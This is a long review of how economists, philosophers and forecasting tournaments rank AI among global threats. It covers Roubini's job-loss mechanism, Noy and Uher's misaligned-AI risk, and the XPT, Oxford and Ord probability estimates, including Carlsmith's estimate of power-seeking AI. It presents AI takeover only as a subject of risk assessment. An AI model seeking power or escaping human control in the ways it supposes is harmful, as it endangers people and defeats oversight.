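Roubini (2022), in *MegaThreats*, gave a chapter to each of ten "dangerous trends":

1. a worldwide debt crisis
2. the private and public failures that let debts build up
3. ageing populations, with pensions and health care that governments have not funded
4. easy money, and the booms and busts that follow it
5. stagflation, which is high inflation combined with stagnant growth
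6. currency crashes and financial instability
7. the end of globalisation
8. AI
9. a new cold war between the United States and China
10. climate change

Six of Roubini's ten megathreats concern debt, money or ageing, which fits his specialty in financial crises. AI is the only technology with its own chapter. The book treats nuclear weapons as part of the rivalry between great powers, and pandemics mostly as shocks that make other problems worse. AI probably got a chapter because it directly affects jobs and wages, which economists know more about than missiles or viruses.

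Roubini's list consists of trends rather than events, so it has no natural place for probabilities. Nobody can sensibly give the chance of "ageing" the way geologists give the chance of an eruption. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on ‘megathreats,’ ‘polycrises,’ and ‘doom loops’ with Nouriel Roubini*, an interview taped two months after the book came out, he compared the list to a ten-by-ten matrix in which every threat affects every other. That makes ninety possible one-way links, and a threat can matter mainly for its effects on the rest. Trade wars, for example, raise costs and can lead to real wars.

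Roubini's benchmark for the size of a megathreat was the period from 1914 to 1945, with its two world wars, influenza pandemic and Great Depression. He feared that the megathreats could end 75 years of relative peace and prosperity and bring back something similar. This is a much lower threshold than extinction, and Bostrom would have called most of that period's disasters endurable.

Asked which megathreat worried him most, Roubini named stagflation and a debt crisis in the short run, and war among great powers and climate change over the medium to long term. He did not name AI for either period. In the same interview, he counted eleven forces that would slow growth and raise prices, and only one, technological innovation, that had historically done the opposite.

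### From automation to debt

In *The AI Threat*, an edited excerpt from the book, Roubini (2023) explained how AI could damage an economy while making it more productive.

1. AI takes over routine work, then skilled office work, and finally creative work.
2. Displaced workers have fewer places to go. In earlier industrial revolutions they moved from farms to factories and from factories to services, but the new jobs in services often depended on knowledge, which people no longer monopolise.
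3. Wages fall for most workers. The gains go to those who own the machines and to roughly the top 5% by skill.
4. Consumer demand weakens, because poorer households spend nearly all their income while the rich save more of theirs. Companies sell less and cut more jobs.
5. People who have lost income borrow to get by, which adds to a debt burden that was already too large. Poorer countries are especially exposed.

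The argument depends mostly on the second step, since people have predicted permanent technological unemployment for two centuries and have so far been wrong. Roubini acknowledged this record and cited the economist David Autor's example of cash machines, which reduced the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but banks then opened more branches and gave tellers other work. He replied that AI affects nearly every industry at once, and that the new giant companies employ few people. In late 2021 Facebook's parent company, Meta, was worth $942 billion and had about 60,000 workers, while Ford was worth $77 billion and had 186,000.

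Some of his other evidence is weaker. He compared a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were highly vulnerable to computers with the 25% unemployment of the Great Depression, but the estimate counts jobs that machines might be able to do, not people out of work. He also cited a finding by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one extra robot per thousand workers reduces employment by 0.2% and wages by 0.5%. Those robots mostly did physical work, so it is hard to know how far the result applies to software that writes reports.

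A hypothetical economy illustrates the fourth step. Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of income and spend 95% of it, while owners receive $40 and spend 60%. Total consumption is $57 + $24 = $81. If AI shifts $10 from workers to owners, consumption falls to $47.50 + $30 = $77.50. Demand weakens, as Roubini expected, unless owners invest what they save or the government spends more. But if AI also raises total income by about 4.5%, consumption returns to $81. Workers are still worse off, and total income has to rise by 20% to restore their original $60. Fairly modest growth can therefore prevent the slump in demand without reducing inequality much, and the severity of the whole sequence depends on how much AI raises growth.

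Roubini proposed taxing the winners, which could pay for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) or better public services. Governments could also give each person a share in all companies, which he described as a form of socialism. He expected fierce political fights over any of these.

### Machines that surpass people

The chapter also warns of the "singularity", the point at which machines outstrip human intelligence and technological growth becomes uncontrollable, a danger that has little to do with demand or debt. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Roubini that this point was about twenty years and five major innovations away. Roubini also quoted the historian Yuval Harari, who thinks that *Homo sapiens* is finished unless people merge with computers, and cited similar fears from Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

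Roubini discussed the end of human control in much less detail than the economic threats. He explained each link between automation and debt, but for the loss of control he mostly relied on famous people's warnings. He came closest to describing a mechanism when he cited the legal scholar Matthew Scherer on systems that pursue a fixed objective even when doing so endangers humanity, but he did not develop the point. He also seemed unsure whether superhuman machines would be a disaster. Near the end he wondered whether a pandemic, climate change or war might destroy the world before "rational machines come to the rescue".

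Roubini also treated the two fears as one in *The Age of Megathreats*, where he recalled that as a young man he had never imagined AI might "destroy most jobs and render Homo sapiens obsolete". These outcomes are very different, because unemployed people can vote, protest and receive benefits, and it is not clear that an obsolete species could do any of these things.

### From threat to "first order"

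ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the book, and by early 2024 AI was one of the main subjects at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Roubini responded in *Is AI Really the Biggest Threat* that human stupidity dominates the world far more than AI does. He argued that politics was too dysfunctional to deal with even the most obvious dangers, such as climate change, pandemics and the rivalry between America and China. This lowered AI's position relative to other threats, but he withdrew nothing he had written about jobs. He still blamed labour-saving technology for part of the rise in inequality, and inequality for part of the backlash against democracy.

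The larger change in Roubini's outlook was public by January 2026. He now expected AI to lift American growth to as much as 4% a year by the end of the decade, according to Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). He thought the gains could outweigh the combined drag from tariffs, government finances and geopolitical shocks by four to one, and he called technology "first order" and everything else second order.

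Roubini was ranking influences on American growth, so this isn't a new ranking of the megathreats with AI reclassified as a benefit. A four-to-one ratio in growth is compatible with a serious chance of a great-power war, which would do most of its harm in ways that GDP doesn't measure. The ratio also doesn't show how the gains would be distributed.

Roubini returned to that question in July 2026, in a television interview about the American pension system. Ma (2026), in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*, reports that he expected AI and robots to replace much of the workforce within 20 to 25 years, so raising the retirement age would not be enough to rescue pensions. He forecast annual growth of 6% by 2040 and 10% by 2050, and said that governments would have to share out the proceeds. They could do this afterwards, by taxing the winners to pay for a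 basic income, or in advance, through "some form of socialism" in which the state owns part of the big technology companies. He denied that this was gloomy, since it assumed very fast growth and machines that did all the work.

Roubini keeps the first half of his 2022 mechanism, in which machines replace workers and the gains go to a few owners, and he proposes the same two remedies. He has changed how much growth he expects and how confident he is that governments will share it. If growth rose steadily from 4% in 2030 to 6% in 2040 and 10% in 2050, the economy would be about three and a half times as large in 2050 as in 2030. Workers would then earn as much in total as before even if their share of income fell from 60% to 17%. Weak demand is a much smaller worry in an economy growing that fast.

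So Roubini still saw the threat but came to think that the gains were larger. His optimism has a weak point that he identified himself in 2024. A steady total doesn't help someone who has lost all their wages, so his forecast is good news for most people only if governments tax some of the most powerful companies in history and redistribute the money. He had called these same governments too dysfunctional to handle obvious risks. By July 2026 he considered redistribution inevitable, and he pointed to a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake. That is some evidence of willingness, but it is a very small part of what his plan would need.

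The hopeful scenario was not entirely new either. *Warned of “Megathreats” and a Secular Boom*, on Nouriel Roubini's website, now presents his 2022 book as a warning that also foresaw a long technology-led boom, with AI and clean energy from nuclear fusion. The claim is partly fair. In an interview published by McKinsey Global Institute, Roubini described a dystopian chapter 11 and a more utopian chapter 12, in which good leadership and new technologies solve many of the problems. But he added that the dystopia looked more likely, and he has since changed the odds he gives the two futures.

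### Misaligned AI among four neglected risks

In the same year, Noy and Uher (2022), two economists at Victoria University of Wellington, wrote about a different AI threat in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*. They started from economists' failure to foresee the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 economic collapse, and asked what else the profession was missing. They looked for risks with a non-trivial probability that could cause far more damage than either event, perhaps even near-extinction, and chose solar flares, supervolcanoes, deadly pandemics and misaligned AI. They left out nuclear war and asteroid impacts, explaining that they had picked the four risks they considered most significant and that others should question the choice.

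The selection is open to question because two of the four meet the criteria only if different events are grouped under one name. A solar storm like that of 1859, which disrupted telegraphs, might happen about once a century. One study put the cost of a comparable storm today at up to $3.4 trillion in the first year, though other researchers doubt that it would do lasting damage to power grids. A flare strong enough to threaten extinction may occur once in 20 million years, which makes its chance about 1 in 200,000 per century. Neither event is therefore both plausible and existential. The same problem applies less strongly to supervolcanoes. A supereruption has a chance of about 0.6% per century, but Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at only 0.01%.

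Engineered pandemics and AI fit the criteria better, if the published estimates are anywhere near right. Noy and Uher made no estimate of their own for AI. They quoted three kinds of figure:

- an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, which gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction before 2100, against 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one
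- Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI within a century
- a one in three chance, from a survey of experts, that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad"

The last figure is conditional on superintelligence existing, and "bad" includes many outcomes less severe than extinction, so the figure is not a higher estimate of the same thing.

Noy and Uher concluded from these sources that AI was probably the most dangerous of the four risks and the hardest to predict. Their survey, like Andrew Leigh's later lecture, mostly reports other people's judgements, so it adds little to the evidence that AI belongs first. The comparison also left out nuclear war and climate change, so it doesn't show that AI ranks above either of them.

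Their more original finding concerned the state of the economics. For volcanoes they could cite a monitoring system that would cost $370 million a year and bring at least ten times that in expected benefits. For AI they found no estimates of specific social and economic effects, or of what it would cost to reduce the risk and what that would achieve. The danger they ranked highest was the one economists had studied least. (Jones's model of spending on AI safety came three years later.)

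Near the end, they mentioned that AI also has less extreme risks, which some observers find more worrying than extinction. They cited Acemoglu as one of these observers but set the risks aside. They also noted that well-aligned AI could make other catastrophes less likely, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so they did not see a high rank for AI as an argument against building it.

### Davies's categories and Smil's record of the past

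Davies's *Apocalypse Next* separates the misuse or consequences of novel technologies from "speculative and science-fictional risks". The choice of heading matters for AI because readers who find it under the second will take it less seriously before they reach any argument. Wagner and Weitzman had in effect put robots in that second category. The announcement of Davies's book lists AI with nuclear war and future pandemics as severe threats, which suggests a more serious view. AI may not fit under a single heading, since criminals who use it to attack a power grid are misusing a novel technology, while a machine takeover still strikes many people as science fiction.

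Davies compared a global catastrophe to a long-odds bet with an infinite or nearly infinite loss, and thought it sensible to buy insurance. Weitzman's reasoning is similar, and Nordhaus's objection to unlimited payments applies to both. Unlike most writers on catastrophe, Davies distrusted global government and megaprojects and preferred many separate experiments by markets, families and local authorities. That approach works well for food stores or vaccines, where a failed experiment harms few people, but it is less convincing if one AI developer's failed experiment could harm everyone.

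The energy and environment scholar Vaclav Smil gave AI the least attention of all. In *The Next 50 Years*, Smil (2005) estimated the likelihood of three classes of sudden catastrophe, none of which includes AI: natural disasters, viral pandemics and "transformational wars". He then compared them with other risks that people do not choose to run.

Smil expanded the work into a book, *Global Catastrophes and Trends* (2008), and promised no grand forecasts. *Predicting the future*, a review by Martin Lewis of Stanford University in Issues in Science and Technology, summarises his conclusions. Smil thought that over the next fifty years natural catastrophes were a real but small risk and an influenza pandemic was almost certain. He worried more about a "megawar" than about terrorism, and expected the effects of global warming to be manageable.

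Smil's method helps to explain AI's absence. He wanted likelihoods that he could quantify, and for sudden catastrophes these come largely from the record of past wars, outbreaks and impacts. AI has no such record, so its absence from his classes can't count as a low estimate of the risk. Lewis made the related criticism that Smil gave too little attention to "unknown unknowns", events that nobody can yet imagine. AI was not one of those in 2008, since Joy and Bostrom had been writing about it for years.

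### One word, two dangers

| Author | What the AI threat consists of | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Roubini, 2022 | Lost jobs, inequality, weak demand and debt, with human obsolescence as a further possibility | One of ten; not among his main worries for the short or the long run |
| Roubini, 2026 | Lost jobs, offset by fast growth and redistribution | The strongest influence on American growth |
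| Noy and Uher | Misaligned AI that takes control, possibly causing extinction | First of four |
| Davies | One of several severe threats | No rank |
| Smil | None | Outside his three classes |

Davies extended Bostrom's division between endurable and terminal risks into a four-level scale of severity: minor, severe but endurable, terminal, and permanent. He placed a severe global depression at the second level and human extinction at the fourth. Roubini's main scenario is a kind of depression, while Noy and Uher's is close to extinction, so the two dangers differ greatly in severity. Averaging Roubini's "one of ten" with Noy and Uher's "first of four" would therefore be meaningless, because the rankings are not on the same scale.

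Davies also observed that severe but endurable disasters often share a cause with terminal ones, so protection against the first kind may also help against the second. This holds for pandemics, because the same vaccine factories serve for both, but less well for AI. A basic income would soften the effects of mass unemployment but would not restrain a misaligned system. Research that made AI systems reliably obedient would reduce the danger of extinction but might increase unemployment, since companies would have fewer reasons to keep people in charge. Slower adoption is one of the few measures that could help with both problems.

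Roubini's forecast of 10% growth assumes that AI will match or exceed human abilities, which is the development Noy and Uher feared most. Someone who became convinced in 2026 that such systems were coming soon could reasonably rank AI higher as a danger on one list and as a benefit on the other. The forecast also assumes that the machines will keep working for people, which Noy and Uher thought nobody yet knew how to ensure.

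## Probability estimates from experts and forecasting tournaments

Noy and Uher, like Andrew Leigh, ranked AI first largely because of estimates that other people had published. The best-known estimates come from a conference questionnaire in 2008, a philosopher's book in 2020 and a forecasting tournament in 2022. All are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes that an event will happen, because there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard. They found that researchers often repeat figures from poorly applied methods even where more robust estimates exist.

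### A questionnaire, a list and a book

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave their best guesses of how likely various disasters were before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%. It was 5% for extinction from superintelligent AI, the figure Noy and Uher quoted, and also 5% for nanotechnology weapons. All wars together came next at 4%, with nuclear war alone at 1%.

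Participants also estimated the chances of at least a million and at least a billion deaths from each threat, and AI's rank depends heavily on the death toll. For a million deaths, AI came seventh out of eight at 10%, ahead of only a nanotechnology accident. For a billion deaths, its median was 5%, the same as for extinction. The typical participant apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. The estimate for nuclear war, by contrast, fell from 30% for a million deaths to 10% for a billion and 1% for extinction.

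Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, although some of those may have meant zero, and they did not say how many people had responded. They also warned of "unpacking bias", the tendency to give a higher total when a question splits an event into parts, and of the tendency to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. The respondents had just spent days discussing catastrophes, so such events would have come to mind easily.

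Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, drew up a longer list in four groups:

- **Current risks:** extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemics and the collapse of the global system.
- **Exogenic risks**, which come from outside human society: asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.
- **Emerging risks:** synthetic biology, nanotechnology, AI and unknown consequences.
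- **Global policy risk:** bad global governance in the future.

Pamlin and Armstrong set out to list risks whose impact could be "infinite" for practical purposes, but they left out those that nobody can do anything about, such as nearby gamma-ray bursts. They gave AI a probability of 0 to 10%, a range wide enough to rank it either first or last, and described their probabilities as placeholders for later research to improve.

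In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. These figures cover more than extinction, so they should be somewhat higher than the Oxford figures even if everyone agreed about the dangers. They are also one person's considered judgement.

Ord later lowered his estimate for climate change, but his original total of about 1 in 6 is still used. Leigh added in a lecture for the Australian Treasury that surveys of experts have produced similar figures. That is true of the Oxford survey but not of the 2022 tournament, where experts gave a median of 6% for extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 1%.

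### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or biology, and others in catastrophic risk generally. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, set out the four stages:

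1. Each person made private forecasts before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise their answers.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made its final changes.

The tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Participants gave probabilities for both by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and wrote more than five million words of explanation.

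Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers paid cash to participants whose comments and explanations were voted most helpful by their teammates. For dates after 2030, they also used "reciprocal scoring", in which people predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say and earn more the closer they get. This rewards people for understanding views they reject, but not for being right when everyone else is wrong.

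The organisers handled questions about the worst pathogens separately because they feared that debating how to kill a tenth of humanity might generate dangerous ideas. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, participants answered these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Only seven biology specialists completed the second survey.

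### The threats side by side

The table shows the Oxford medians, Ord's figures and the tournament's final medians. In the "specialists" columns, AI experts answered for AI, nuclear experts for nuclear weapons and biology experts for pathogens, while the total comes from all the experts. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Threat | Oxford 2008: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Specialists: catastrophe by 2100 |
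|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | – | – | – | – | – |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% | 9% | 20% |

AI ranks first, or ties for first, in every column about extinction or existential catastrophe. But superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. If their medians are roughly consistent, they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* gives one reason the nuclear figure is low, which is that a war between great powers would mostly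 hit the Northern Hemisphere and nobody would target some inhabited places, such as isolated Pacific islands. A virus might also miss the people there. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's analysis of the results, suggests that AI ranked higher because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

The time horizon affects the ranking just as much. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2030 at 0.001%, ten times their figure for AI. For extinction by 2050, their figure for AI was three times their figure for nuclear weapons, and by 2100 it was five times.

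The specialists' figures are harder to read as a ranking because different people produced each row. The nuclear medians come from 13 specialists and the AI medians from about 30. In these figures, engineered pathogens are more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but when Williams treated all the experts as one group, they ranked biological threats below both AI and nuclear weapons.

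Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, said that Ord and the superforecasters disagreed about absolute risks but agreed about the ratios between threats. This holds fairly well for nuclear war, which Ord considered 10 times as dangerous as natural hazards and the superforecasters considered about 17 times as dangerous. It doesn't hold for AI, which Ord considered 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters considered only five times as dangerous.

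Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about some threats, but both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004%. Forecasters had much less evidence about nuclear catastrophe. Many took its base rate to be zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the threshold, and then disagreed about how much to add for near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis and about how severe a nuclear winter would be. The two groups disagreed most about AI, for which forecasters had no comparable past cases.

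Those who worried about AI argued that a hostile system would have many ways to cause a catastrophe, including pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Sceptics replied that people would defend themselves, that AI would improve security as well as weaken it, and that a hostile system would gain little from the difficult work of killing people in remote places.

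Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' low figure. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI specialists, it rose from 2% to 6%. The superforecasters therefore seem to have thought that humanity would very probably survive the century even if machines could do all human work.

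### Why argument changed so little

At the first stage, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and AI specialists put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve. This change may not be the result of persuasion. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the most worried specialists left early, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

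The format probably did not help participants persuade one another. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that efforts to persuade were spread too thinly over 59 questions. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype. Other participants complained that they argued in written comments with near-anonymous teammates, and one recalled usually waiting more than a week for a reply. Ezra Karger, the research director, described exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that it was only one philosopher's opinion.

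Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggested that participants' views may not have converged because people were looking for support for what they already believed rather than carefully weighing the evidence. People who do this are especially unlikely to converge when no result will arrive soon enough to prove them wrong. In line with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

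The institute later tried a more intensive method with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. One group put the risk from AI by 2100 at about 25% and the other at about 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought that by the end they largely understood one another, but their estimates hardly converged. The organisers also searched for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement. The best one they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

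The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader class of AI disasters over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, and a sceptic could rank AI low among threats this century but very high over the next thousand years.

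### AI researchers and newer panels

Other surveys have asked AI researchers, who know the technology better but mostly have no special training in forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) worded its questions in two ways, asking either for the year by which an event would have a given probability or for the probability of the event by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they produced different answers for every forecast in the survey. The paper averaged the two.

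A larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in 2023 collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. The medians of 5% and 10% that Jones cited come from this survey, and they again differed with the wording of the question. The survey is now mainly a record of what researchers believed before the AI systems of the following three years.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned to narrower questions. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025, it recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models had reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If these annual rates held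 for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

This design has an advantage over questions about 2100 because anyone can check whether a model has passed the test. It also measures AI as a risk multiplier, which the earlier exercises did not measure separately. But an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is several thousand times smaller than a catastrophe as the tournament defines it, so the result cannot be added to the table above.

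For *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, the institute asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that the specialists' estimate was 5%, half the public's but well above the superforecasters'. Both groups also estimated how much particular policies would reduce the risk. For formal reviews of the safeguards against accidental launch, the specialists estimated 20% and the superforecasters 10%.

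### Who answers

Specialists have usually given higher figures than superforecasters for human-made threats. They may know more, but people who think a danger is large are also more likely to make a career of studying it, and probably more likely to spend months on a tournament about it. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard AI as a leading threat. Eight of the fourteen biology specialists were graduate students, and Williams cautioned that the fourteen were not a representative sample of the field.

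Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their success at predicting elections, prices and protests, typically no more than two years ahead. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to a technology without precedent. A forecaster who has done well for years by assuming that dramatic events are rare will do badly when one happens.

Medians also hide a huge spread. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports the raw figures as yearly risks. When these are converted to total risks for the period to 2100, the lowest non-zero forecast for AI is about 1 in 100 billion, and 5% of the non-zero forecasts are below roughly 1 in a million. Some people answered exactly zero. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.01% and the tenth says 20%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 2%, two hundred times as high. The choice between them can easily change which threat ranks first.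 Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the mean, whereas the median protects against a single careless or eccentric answer.

### Very small numbers

Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited online. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the specialists' figures. The researchers then showed the same people the true probabilities of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

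This doesn't prove that the second answer was better. People may have anchored on the list, staying close to the numbers they had just seen. When the researchers removed the rarest events from it, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely" rather than a particular figure. Percentages can distort answers upward, because people usually see them in contexts where a 1% chance is already very low.

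An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts, who had mostly formed their views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it at the time of Karger's interview. Even if experts were a thousand times less susceptible than the public, their answers could still shift by a factor of several hundred.

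Very small estimates have another weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained with the example of particle accelerators. When physicists calculate that a disaster has a chance of one in a billion, the figure assumes that their theory, model and arithmetic are all correct. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

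The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the risk in that case is 0.1%, this possibility alone adds 0.001%, ten times the original estimate. Such doubt changes a large estimate much less. If there were a 50% chance that Ord's reasoning about AI was completely wrong, and the true risk in that case were zero, his 10% estimate would fall only to 5%.

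Doubt about the argument therefore tends to raise tiny estimates much more than it lowers large ones. But someone still has to guess the risk if the argument is flawed, usually with even less evidence than for the first estimate. Used carelessly, the formula would make almost any imagined danger look serious.

### No feedback

Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned a few months before the tournament that forecasters of existential risk get only slow feedback and have few good substitutes for it. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would do little to show which group's forecast was better. Considering AI alone, the superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the specialists' implies 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor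 of only 1.03.

Researchers have therefore looked for early signs of who is more reliable, such as accuracy on short-term questions. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* reports almost no relation between people's accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their views of long-run risk.

The other candidate is skill at predicting other participants' answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) emphasises how strongly this skill correlated with optimism. The most skilled fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the least skilled fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps the participants who best understood the arguments for a high risk had found them unconvincing.

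Another explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone with unusual views will predict the group badly. Most participants gave fairly low estimates, so pessimists would look like poor judges of opinion whether or not they were right about the risk. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. The sample of AI specialists was also small, with five people in the best-scoring fifth.

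### Whether the numbers help

Karger's main defence of the exercise is that policymakers rely on probabilities anyway but rarely state them, and that words are a poor substitute. He recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI. A listener would have placed her among the sceptics had she not, when pressed for a number, suggested about 15%, which is higher than Ord's estimate.

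He also compared the tournament with the surveys of professional economic forecasters, which have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. Such a series can be useful even if its estimates are too high or too low, because it shows when opinion shifts. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most did not want to change their forecasts.

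Probability estimates are most useful when forecasters show how they reached them, because readers can then change the steps they disagree with. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used four steps to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power and do more than about a trillion dollars of damage. He gave 65% to such systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65% to some of them seeking power in harmful ways. The product is about 14%. A reader who thinks the third step is only half as likely can replace 40% with 20% and get 7%.

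*Exaggerating the risks*, a series of blog posts, argues that the figures of 1 to 3.3% that leading effective altruists give for a biological existential catastrophe are too high, and that it is hard to get them to describe the threat directly. The tournament results partly support this second criticism. Biology specialists and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons, but the specialists' figure for extinction from an engineered pathogen was a hundred times the superforecasters'. Either the specialists had in mind some route to extinction that the questions did not cover, or their overall estimate was not closely connected to their views about how extinction would happen.

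Better probabilities might also make little difference to decisions. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) draws on experience in risk management and insurance to argue that decision-makers are usually poorly equipped to use probabilities. The paper, part of a dispute with Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, also calls for evidence that refining probabilities brings real benefits. Yes-or-no forecasts also leave out how severe a catastrophe would be. The tournament's definition counts the death of 11% of humanity and the death of 90% as the same event, although they call for very different preparations.

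A tournament can make people examine their views, even if it rarely changes them much. *The Extinction Tournament* starts from a personal estimate of 33% for extinction from AI. It looks for faults in the tournament's incentives and participants, does not find enough to dismiss the results, and lowers the estimate to between 20 and 25%. It also notes that the experts and superforecasters had been just as stubborn with one another.

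People may not need to agree on a probability before they act. Karger suspected that groups whose estimates of the danger differ tenfold might still support the same rules, such as making AI developers liable for harm. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament also agreed on where to direct extra resources. Both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only after the tournament, when they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these threats.

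## How business leaders and the public rank AI

Participants in the forecasting tournament estimated how likely each disaster was. Survey questions for leaders and the public are usually looser, such as which threats would do the most harm or which ones people fear, and many cover only the next few years. The wording greatly affects where AI ranks. In one survey, the same people ranked AI 8th, 30th and 5th on three different questions.

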